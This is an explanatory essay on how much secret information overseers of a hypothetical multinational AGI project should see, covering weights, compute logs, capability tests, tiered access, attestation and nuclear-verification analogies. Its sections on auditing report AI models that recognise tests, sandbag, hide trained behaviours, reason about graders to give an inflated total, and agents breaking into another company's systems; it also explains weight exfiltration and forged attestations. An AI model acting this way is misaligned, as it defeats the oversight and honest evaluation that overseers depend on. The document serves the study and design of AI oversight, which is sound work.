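# What the overseers of a secret international AI project should be allowed to see

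## What would a joint AI project hold, and what do its overseers have to decide?

A joint AI project is a single programme, owned or directed by several states, that secretly develops the most capable AI systems. People who write about the idea usually compare it with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or with CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. No such project exists as of December 2026, but there are proposals, and at least one includes vote shares and a draft treaty.

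A joint AI project would have good reason for secrecy, since nobody can take back a stolen model. But the parliaments, courts and inspectorates that normally check large government programmes need information to do so. How much each body should see depends on what the project's files would contain and what that body has to decide.

### What there is to keep secret

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train a model, developers start with random weights, run enormous quantities of text, images and code through it, and adjust the weights a little after each batch to bring the outputs closer to the ones they want. The finished weights are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

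Training takes computing power, or compute, which developers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The government revoked the order in January 2025. Training runs on specialised chips in data centres, and the software that assigns work to the chips can keep a log of that work.

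Developers find out what a model can do by testing it, because nobody can tell from its weights. For example, they ask it to find flaws in software or to plan the steps towards a biological weapon, and then score the result.

So a joint project would hold at least five kinds of information that an overseer might ask for:

- Weights: the learned numbers that make up the model.
- Capability results: the findings of tests of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks.
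- Incident records: the account and underlying logs of an event in which a system, safeguard or person failed or broke a rule. A model that got out of its test environment would produce one, and so would an employee who copied a file without permission.
- Compute logs: which chips ran which work, when and for how long.
- Deliberation records: the minutes, memos, votes and dissents that show how the project reached a decision.

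These are close to what auditors of AI companies already want. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews. The interviews are a way to check whether the other items, which are all records, are reliable.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) ranks a company's information by the harm that disclosure could do. Weights, test results and system logs are the most sensitive. Incident records rank a step below, because they show where controls fail under pressure. Board minutes are near the bottom, on the reasoning that a leak would mostly embarrass the company.

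The last of these placements probably doesn't carry over from a company to a group of states. If nine governments argued about releasing a model, the minutes would reveal what each government fears, and possibly what its intelligence services believe about a rival.

### Intelsat for AGI

The most concrete proposal is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. It calls the proposed body "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that several Western governments and Japan set up in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites.

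Intelsat appeals to Forethought because the United States dominated it and still accepted limits. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

The AGI version would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, matter to the supply of advanced chips. Countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would get 52% of the equity, the other eight founders would share 15%, countries that agree not to train their own frontier models would share 10%,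 and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could buy equity but not votes.

A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States can settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), though the draft treaty text in the appendix requires only the two-thirds of votes. These decisions include which company develops the models, what constraints apply to the values that developers train into them, when a model is deployed, and whether to release any weights. The United States can block any of these decisions but can't pass one alone. The nine founders together hold 67% of the equity, which is just over two-thirds of the votes if every other share carries a vote.

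The project would contract one or more companies to build its models (Forethought mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leadership of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

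The weights get the most elaborate protection. The project would encrypt them and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them without the agreement of six. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests Shamir's secret sharing for this, a standard cryptographic method. Applied to the decryption key, it would work as follows. Take a polynomial

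f(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

in arithmetic modulo a large prime number, where a₀ is the key and the other coefficients are random. Each founder receives the value of f at a different non-zero point. Six values fix a fifth-degree polynomial completely, so any six founders can compute a₀. Five values fit every possible key equally well, so five founders who conspire learn nothing. There is a practical limit, however: with ordinary hardware, chips need the decrypted weights to run the model. The scheme therefore protects a stored copy much better than it protects a model in daily use.

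The proposal names no parliament, court or inspectorate with authority over the project. The project would have a board of governors with a seat for each country that supplies more than 1% of the investment, but this board is made up of the project's owners. Members would need the project's approval to train their own models with more than 10^27 operations, and would have to accept checks that those models can't automate much of AI research, but no such threshold applies to the project itself.

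Ordinary members might not see much either. The original Intelsat gave its members free access to all inventions, technical data and information. For members of the AGI project, Forethought lists profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. Leaving out technical data is understandable, but it makes a government that has paid for the project dependent on what the project's managers choose to tell it.

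The note appeared as work in progress, with a warning that the specifics are almost certainly off. In another footnote in the Forethought newsletter, the author reports being more hesitant than before about whether an international AGI project is desirable at all.

Hastings-Woodhouse sets out who would report to whom in more detail, though for a project the US government would run alone. Technical teams would report at regular intervals (quarterly, for example), each time they increased computing by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a capability on a fixed list. They could also send dissent through a protected channel. Reports on dangerous capabilities would go to a board, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a risk monitoring team. Congress would give the board its legal power to approve or stop work, but is not listed as a recipient.

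Current diplomacy is nowhere near producing a joint project. The talks between the United States and China in November 2026 were to cover good practice in testing models and a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Around the same time, President Trump declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. Canada, France and a few other governments support the "Paris call" on AI safety, as do companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China has signed. Canada has also joined Europe's shared supercomputer network, which lets Canadian researchers and businesses apply for time on a machine in Germany,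 according to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*.

### Parliamentarians, judges and inspectors

The three kinds of overseer differ in what they decide, and most of the differences in what they need follow from that.

Parliamentarians decide on money, mandate and policy. The Dutch parliament might have to vote on the next instalment of the country's investment, or on whether its government should support deployment of a model that some of the project's scientists consider unsafe. Before either vote, it needs to know what the model can do, how sure the testers are and whether anyone inside the project objected, and it needs to learn this from somebody it has reason to believe. It rarely needs to know how the model works.

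Judges decide on legality and on the rights of individuals, one dispute at a time. For example, an engineer might claim that the project dismissed her for reporting a safety problem, or a company might challenge a refusal to let it train a large model. Forethought's plan would also produce some hard cases, because the members would vote on whether an outside country is "in good standing", and a country that lost the vote would lose its trade in AI products. A judge in any of these cases would need fewer documents than an inspector, but would probably need them in full, because each side will contest the other's paraphrase.

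Inspectors decide whether the project's declarations are true. If it declares that it has destroyed a copy of the weights, or that a safeguard blocked every attack in testing, inspectors have to be able to find out if that is false. They need raw material and a presence on site, perhaps through an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with much the same access as its staff.

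Such checking may be limited at present. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, to the highest, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. They judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. An inspectorate set up soon would therefore be much better at catching a careless project than one determined to deceive it.

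Real institutions mix these jobs. A parliamentary committee can hire engineers to inspect the project, and a treaty could let inspectors order a halt. It therefore makes more sense to base access on what each decision requires than on a body's rank. The head of a defence committee, for example, may be far senior to any inspector but have no use for a compute log.

### Four tests for a disclosure

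Four questions help to settle whether an overseer should receive a piece of secret information:

1. Which decision needs it?
2. What would a leak cost?
3. Would a less revealing form do?
4. How fast does the secret lose its value?

Take the question whether the project has trained a model beyond its agreed limit. Forethought's threshold of 10^27 operations applies to models that countries train outside the project, whether or not they are members, so suppose that the founders had also capped the project, at 10^28 operations for any one model. The computing that goes into a training run is roughly

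number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved.

An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second in a number format common in training, and large runs might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a million H100s would need about 290 days to reach the limit. Everything in this calculation except the chip's specifications comes from the compute log.

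Inspectors need the log most directly, because they have to decide whether the project's declaration that it stayed under the limit is true. Parliamentarians decide whether to keep funding the project or change the limit, and for that they need the inspectors' finding and the size of any excess. The size matters because an overrun of 3% might come down to an accounting dispute, unlike a run of three times the limit. A judge gets involved only if somebody brings a case, and then needs the log entries for the disputed run.

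A leak of the bare answer would embarrass the project and give rivals some idea of its scale. A leak of the full log would be much worse, since it would show how many chips the project has, how fast it is adding more, how it splits them between training and experiments, and roughly when to expect the next model. A leak of the weights would give rivals the model itself. The weights also wouldn't settle the question, because training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or fragment of a word) of training data, and the files show the number of weights but not the amount of data.

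Whether a less revealing form would be enough depends on the overseer. A parliamentary committee can work with "under the limit" or "over it by about a tenth", provided that inspectors vouch for the answer. A summary is useless to the inspectors, because a total that the project has prepared only repeats its declaration. They have to see the log's entries, and they also need a way to find chips that the log leaves out.

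As for time, training compute at the frontier has been growing four- to fivefold a year, on the Epoch AI figures that Gomez and colleagues cite. If that continues, about a year and a half after a run of 10^28 operations the largest runs elsewhere will be ten times bigger, and the size of the old one will interest mainly historians. The location and defences of the data centres stay sensitive for longer. (Some proposals would publish nearly all of a project's research from the start, which would leave much less to sort in this way.)

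Delay also limits what the overseers can do. If they get an answer a year after the run, people are already using the model. A monthly running total would show the project at half its limit after about five months, when the overseers could still stop the run.

In this example, nobody gets the weights. Inspectors get the log during training, parliamentarians get a short finding soon afterwards, and a judge gets the disputed entries if there is a case.

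All of this assumes that the founders set the limit as a number of operations. A different kind of limit could require inspectors to see different secrets, which its drafters may not notice. Hastings-Woodhouse regards "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, as a better guide to what a model can do, but measuring it requires some knowledge of the project's research. Forethought's condition that members' models must not be able to automate AI research is a limit on capability, and compute logs can't show whether a model meets it. Inspectors would need capability results, and all four questions would apply to those results too.

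### Tiered disclosure

Tiered disclosure means giving each overseer as much information as its task requires. Gomez and colleagues have published a small version of it for the internal auditors of AI companies. They cite as a precedent the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential supervisory information, which it gathers when supervising banks. They say these rules restrict access by role, purpose and sensitivity.

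| Tier | What they see | How they see it | What they assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist auditors | Governance documents, policies, staff and finance records | Read-only, on the company's ordinary systems | Governance and procedures |
| Technical evaluators | Weights, logs of simulated attacks, tests of dangerous capabilities, forensic evidence from security incidents | In a clean room, with no outside network and no export of data | Whether the model and the systems around it keep risk under control |

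A clean room in this sense is a closed working environment where the evaluator uses a remote desktop on a separate network, with the clipboard, external drives and screen capture disabled. The company logs everything the evaluator does. For the most sensitive items, such as the keys to encrypted weights, the evaluator must go in person to a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

The tiers are useful because they base access on each overseer's work rather than on how much that person is trusted. A generalist auditor who checks whether the board approved a release has no reason to handle the model weights, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

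These tiers fit a joint project only loosely, however. Both serve one company and report to its board, whereas a joint project's overseers stand outside it and answer to different states. Judges don't appear in the table. Parliamentarians look like generalists, but their decisions depend on capability results and incidents, which the table reserves for the clean room. They would need conclusions from that material without the material itself. Brundage and colleagues handle a similar problem by sending full audit reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summarised or redacted ones to everyone else.

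An overseer who sees only governance papers can also be badly misled. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. Procedures were documented, but audits of what people actually did found a systematic failure to follow them. Auditing standards partly address this problem by restricting auditors who can't get enough evidence to offering "limited assurance". Gomez and colleagues also want auditors to state how the missing access affects their conclusions. An inspectorate could follow the same rule, so that a parliament reading "no breach found" would also learn whether the inspectors had seen the log or only the project's summary of it.

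## Do overseers need the model weights?

"Access to the weights" can mean four things. An overseer might hold a copy of the files on its own computers. It might examine the model in place, reading and changing the numbers inside it while it runs on the project's machines. It might query the model by sending prompts and reading the replies. Or it might only want to know that the model under test is the one the project uses.

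No overseer has a good reason to hold a copy of the model weights. Inspectors need access to everything else, and parliamentarians and judges can mostly rely on what inspectors or expert witnesses find.

| | Parliamentarians | Judges | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the weights | No | No, though they may order the project to preserve one | No |
| Examination in place | Findings only | Through an expert, if the case turns on the model's behaviour | Yes |
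| Querying | Useful as a demonstration | Through an expert | Yes |
| Proof that the tested model is the one in use | On the inspectors' word | For the version in dispute | By their own check |

If inspectors had their own copy of the weights, the project couldn't lock them out, and they could repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes continued access to the same model as important for replication. But the project can keep an old version available on its own servers, and inspectors can report it if they are locked out. A second copy would also give thieves another place to steal the model from.

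### A terabyte and a 50-kilobyte report

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. A thief sending the weights out at one megabyte per second would need about twelve days. At the same rate, a 50-kilobyte inspector's report would take a twentieth of a second.

The project can guard the weights partly by capping and counting the data that leaves its buildings. At 1 megabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes about twelve days to copy out, which gives the guards time to notice, and a short report is too small to hide that much data. If the cap is 100 megabytes a second, the transfer takes under three hours. A cap on network traffic also doesn't stop somebody who can reach the machine from carrying a terabyte out on a drive in a pocket.

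The comparison shows that a report can carry very little of the model, but even a short report can do damage. One page is enough to describe a working method for getting round the safeguards, or the idea behind a new training technique. A typical key for encrypted weights is only 32 bytes long (Forethought's plan divides the weights among the founding members for this sort of reason). Somebody therefore has to check what each report contains, whatever its length.

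Some kinds of examination also produce a great deal of data. A model computes intermediate numbers, called activations, as it produces each reply. If a model has 100 layers and each passes on 10,000 one-byte numbers per token, the activations come to a megabyte per token. A million tokens of test transcripts would produce a terabyte, as much as the weights. Letting inspectors take the activations home would make the cap on outgoing data useless, so inspectors should analyse them on the project's machines and leave with only the results.

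The case for keeping few copies comes mainly from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND. The report describes 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and five levels of security, the highest of which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A joint project would be an obvious target for those states. The report recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. If each site had an independent 2% chance per year of losing its copy, nine sites would have about a 17% chance of at least one loss per year.

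### What querying misses

Black-box access lets evaluators only query the model. White-box access also lets them read and change the activations, compute gradients (which show how a small change to each weight would alter the output) and retrain the model by whatever methods they choose. Anything in between is grey-box access.

White-box access matters most if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and recent models are good at recognising tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Opus 5 before Anthropic released it in July 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when the testers asked Opus 5 to compare pairs, it could tell real usage data from synthetic reproductions with 95% accuracy, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. But in UK AISI's main test of whether the model would sabotage safety research, Opus 5 mentioned that it might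 be in a test only 9.8% of the time.

The model also behaved very well when UK AISI started it off in the middle of an act of sabotage, actively carrying on in 2 of 1,482 samples. But UK AISI warned that it could not be confident that this reflects behaviour in real use, because a model may recognise a test and act on that without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

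A model that remarks less often that it is being tested may still recognize the tests. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's admission that an earlier model made fewer such remarks, but that further analysis suggested it could often still tell tests from real use and didn't mention it.

Readings of a model's activations can help explain errors that its text doesn't. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions, and ran it on a transcript in which Opus 5 audited expenses. One receipt fell under several overlapping rules, so the total counted it twice. The model's visible reasoning included a plan to include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the inflated total without the note. An examiner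 with only the text would have seen the error but no sign of why it happened.

The tool's output is itself generated text and may be wrong. Anthropic used it mostly on transcripts its monitors had already flagged, from an early version of the model, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. In its June 2026 card for another model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that reasoning about graders was again significant and not always visible.

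A simpler instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to recognise a pattern in the activations. Its usual score, AUROC, is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes an experiment using a test of situational awareness, meaning what a model can tell about its own circumstances. Rewording the questions pushed a model's answers below chance, but a probe trained only on the original wording still scored at least 0.98, so the model still contained information that no longer reached its answers.

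Examiners can also steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, for example one that suppresses its recognition of a test, and see what changes. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did this with Claude 4.5, which had shown almost no unsafe behaviour in standard tests, and that the rate rose to 8% in one trial. The paper also argues that white-box control of a model doesn't by itself imply that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. Bad behaviour produced by steering is therefore worth investigating, but an inspector still has to find out whether anything in ordinary use leads to it.

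Steering also doesn't always work better than written instructions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model whose output contains a marker that tracks whether it recognizes that it is being tested. Telling the model in its instructions that the scenario was not an evaluation pushed the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering was less effective.

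### How much the extra access helps

Two experiments have tested whether auditors with deeper access actually catch more, and they give rather different answers.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities in tests. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as using double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of two and a half expected from coin tosses.

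The training worked much better than that score suggests. A single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat improvement as proof of hiding. This matters little for most oversight, because a vote on deployment depends more on what the model can do than on whether it was hiding the ability. But Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities behind a password may be easier to recover than those a model hides for reasons of its own. To use the method, inspectors need permission to retrain a temporary copy on the project's machines.

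In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from looking inside models. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour.

It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, and the model under audit continued them as raw text, outside the chat format. White-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it for the groups trained more thoroughly against confession. On the hardest group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

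This is a real objection to always giving inspectors the deepest access, but it has limits. The investigator often failed to use good evidence when it had it, and specialists might do better. In an earlier game with human auditors, three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one limited to black-box access, although the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. Black-box access also varies. An ordinary chat window, for example, doesn't let the user make the model continue raw text, so inspectors would have to negotiate for more useful forms of black-box access.

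In a newer study, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tried to measure how much access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many of the model's layers the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large the auditor was (their measure of compute). They repeated every combination 64 times and found that how much access helped depended on the task.

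- For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, queries and compute mattered most. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, since the outputs already contain the necessary information.
- For detecting lies by four language models, the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less.

Transcripts and access to hidden layers can partly substitute for each other. A lie detector with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. If the project refuses deep access, inspectors can therefore recover part of the loss by asking to run many more queries.

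However, the lie detectors were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies more access made detection worse. An inspectorate that relied on a detector's score of 0.99 when checking a new model could easily be fooled.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues divide the range of possible access into three levels. They did this to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't define.

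| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, including to versions without safety training; the model's written reasoning; filters on or off | Adds retraining on the evaluator's data and the probabilities of possible next tokens | Adds full access to activations and gradients, and retraining towards any goal |
| Information | Instructions the model runs under, outline of training data, assertions about internal tests | Adds the methods of internal tests | Adds full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |
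| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates, low risk | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or deployment decisions that depend on the results |

The retraining that exposed the sandbagging models requires AL2, while steering requires AL3. Members' votes on deployment should depend on the test results, so AL3 is the natural level for inspectors of a major new model. AL1 would be enough for small updates.

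There is little experience to go on. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey- or white-box access as typical for regulators, which seems optimistic by comparison. Outside evaluators have also had little time, with about a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the outside investigators couldn't query the main model involved.

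Deeper access brings risks. Next-token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and activations and gradients might allow an evaluator to reconstruct some of the weights. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through an interface or on site.

### Whether it is the same model

All of this effort is wasted if the inspectors examine the wrong model, which can happen without any dishonesty. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change a good deal during a 20-day evaluation. UK AISI's results for Opus 5 come from a pre-release version, and Anthropic's internal readings come from an even earlier one.

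The weights are only part of the system. Opus 5 runs with filters that can block a conversation or pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Inspectors who had confirmed the weights would still need to know which filters, instructions and tools are used with them.

A dishonest project could also swap answers. Goyal and colleagues simulated something close to this with 1,500 small classifiers, where a developer sometimes reported the model's response to a different input, picked to look plausible. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored 0.50, the same as chance, however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, the first added 0.05, and the layer between them added almost nothing. Together these bring the auditor's score to about 0.69, which is still weak. The classifiers took only five inputs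 each, so the figures won't carry over to language models, but the problem will, because a plausible answer contains little evidence of where it came from.

### How to check a warhead without seeing it

Arms controllers have faced a similar problem. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began the Trilateral Initiative, to let the agency's inspectors verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. The radiation from a weapon component would prove that the plutonium was there, but it would also reveal parts of the design. Their answer was an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result. It works roughly as follows:

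1. The parties agree on the questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is it weapons-grade, with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, say? Does its mass exceed a set threshold?
2. A detector inside a shielded housing measures the radiation.
3. A simple computer in the same housing compares the measurements with the thresholds and keeps no record of them.
4. A green or red light shows the answer.

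The hard part is getting both sides to trust the device. The host has to be sure that it leaks nothing, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host hasn't rigged it to show green. The inspectors can test it on radioactive sources that aren't secret. They can also have the host supply several identical devices, then pick one at random for the measurement and take another apart. The initiative ended in 2002, and the parties never put its system into routine use. From 2007 the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, worked on the same problem and jointly developed a simple barrier of this kind.

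Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed a design in which the secret measurement never exists. Inspectors want to know whether a warhead is identical to a reference warhead that they accept as genuine. Neutrons pass through the object into a grid of detectors, and a genuine warhead would add a count cᵢ at detector i. The host secretly loads each detector beforehand with N − cᵢ, where N is a number everyone knows. After the measurement, detector i shows

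(N − cᵢ) + cᵢ = N.

A genuine warhead therefore gives the same number in every detector, apart from random noise, and the inspectors learn nothing about its design. A fake leaves a visible pattern. The inspectors randomly choose which set of detectors goes with the reference and which with the object under test, to stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake.

### Fingerprints and attestation

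For AI models, the closest counterpart is a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. If one weight changes, so does the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file with the same fingerprint or to work back to the weights. The project could hand over the fingerprint on the day of the tests. A month later, the inspectors could watch the project's machines recompute it from the files in use, with software the inspectors had checked.

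Comparing fingerprints of the weights works well today, but a match shows only that two files are identical, not which file the chips are running. Developers often convert weights to a less precise format to make a model cheaper to run. This harmless step changes the fingerprint as completely as retraining would, so inspectors need a fingerprint for every version. A fingerprint also can't show that no other copies exist, so it can't confirm a project's claim that it has destroyed a model.

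Hardware attestation is meant to show that the running model uses the weights in the file. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When the machine starts, the chip measures the software being loaded and signs a statement of the result. Anyone with the manufacturer's public key can check the signature. If that software fingerprints the weights before running them, the statement can cover the model too. Some current AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, support attestation.

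Inspectors who rely on a chip's attestations have to trust its manufacturer, which may be uncomfortable for a German or Japanese inspector if the chips and the dominant member are both American. They also have to worry about physical tampering, because the project keeps the machines in its own building. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used cheap equipment on a server's memory connections to extract keys and forge attestations. Seals, cameras and surprise visits would help, but much of the assurance would then come from those measures rather than from the chip.

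Zero-knowledge proofs exist for AI. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a fingerprint, and then proves that a given reply came from those weights without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times larger, and a busy one produces replies continuously, so for now inspectors could check only a small sample of replies, and probably only from smaller models. Charnock and colleagues likewise conclude that tools of this kind, and the protected computing environments known as secure enclaves, must become more efficient and less cumbersome before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

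### One question or many

An information barrier works for warheads because inspectors always ask the same few questions, and physicists know which measurements answer them. Some questions about an AI model are like that. Are these the weights that the inspectors tested in March? Is every model on these machines on the approved list? The project could answer yes or no and reveal almost nothing else.

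Whether a model is dangerous is a different kind of question, because no agreed measurement answers it and examiners work out what to ask as they go. In AuditBench, a tool for examining the model's internals picked up features related to AI regulation, and the investigator asked follow-up questions until the model showed a bias against regulation. A sealed device with two lights, one for yes and one for no, could have detected that bias only if its designers had included the right question in advance. Even with a fixed question, the blue team in the sandbagging game did worse than chance, so a yes or no from such a device might be of little use unless overseers could also examine the evidence behind it.

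It is probably better to use barriers for checking the model's identity, and to let inspectors see what they need on the project's premises, with controls on what they take out. The project then has to trust them with whatever they can remember. The alternative is to let inspectors put a long series of yes-or-no questions through a barrier, choosing each one based on the last answer. But twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a long series could reveal a lot, and the project would want to negotiate over each question.

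## Who should see the results of capability tests?

A sealed device with two lights can't show overseers whether a model is dangerous, so somebody has to test the model and write up the result. The write-up has three parts. The finding is what the model can do and how reliably. The method covers the tasks, the tools and time the testers gave the model, and whether its safeguards were on. The hazardous detail is the model's dangerous output, such as working attack code.

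Parliamentarians should get the finding and a few facts about the method. Inspectors should get the finding, the full method and the hazardous detail. Judges should get whatever part they need to decide a case. Hardly anyone else needs the hazardous detail, except people who can fix the weakness it describes.

### An attack on an invented power company

Suppose the project has a new model attack a copy of a power company's computer network, with ten hours for each attempt. The model takes control of the network in 14 of 40 attempts with the safeguards off, and in none of 40 with them on. Two of the 14 successful attacks use a flaw in commercial software that the manufacturer doesn't know about.

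| | Finding | Method | Hazardous detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarian | Both success rates, and what the testers think they mean for real networks | Number and length of attempts, safeguards on or off, whether inspectors repeated the test | Only the fact that an unrepaired flaw exists |
| Judge | The result as the managers knew it on the date in dispute | The full test report, if the parties contest it | Through an expert, if the case turns on it |
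| Inspector | Everything | Everything, including transcripts of failed attempts | Yes, on the project's machines |
| Public | That the model can sometimes take over an undefended network of this kind | An outline | Nothing |

Of all the rows in the table, the judge's depends most on the case. In a case like the dismissed engineer's, the court needs to know which results her managers had read when they dismissed her, but it doesn't need the attack code. The software's manufacturer isn't in the table, but it needs to know about the flaw before anyone else so that it can fix it.

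Parliamentarians need some of the method because the finding means little without it. "The safeguards blocked every attack" sounds conclusive. But if a model fails 40 times out of 40, its true success rate could still be as high as 7%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. An attacker who has a 7% chance each time and can try 20 times will get through with a probability of

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 77%,

if the attempts are independent. The 14 successes out of 40 are just as imprecise, and fit a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 50%. A member who has to vote on deployment should therefore see the number of attempts next to every rate.

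Findings can be hazardous too. In biology, a report that the model solved one particular step of a difficult process would show readers which step to ask about. The public version of such a report should name the field and say how serious the result is, but leave out the step. Parliamentarians probably don't need to know the step either.

### The committee that didn't know how many bombs there were

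American legislators once had a very strong right to information about a secret weapons programme and still did not receive the most important finding. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a civilian commission and created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, to oversee it. The Act required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

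In January 1949 the committee had a new chairman, the senator who had been the act's principal author. McMahon (1949), in *Address by Senator Brien McMahon Before the Economic Club of Detroit*, said that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. Only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the number was five, fifty or five hundred. (Figures that the government later declassified put it at about 50 at the end of 1948 and about 170 a year after that.)

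McMahon considered the committee "indisputably entitled" to the figures, but he asked whether its eighteen members should request them, because each extra person who knew would make a leak more likely. The committee had never had a leak. The speech records no refusal by the commission, so the members seem to have held back out of caution.

McMahon also doubted whether the number would be useful to people who couldn't share it. Of Michigan's two senators, only Vandenberg sat on the committee. McMahon asked whether the other, Ferguson, could properly vote on taxes or the size of the armed forces purely on Vandenberg's say-so.

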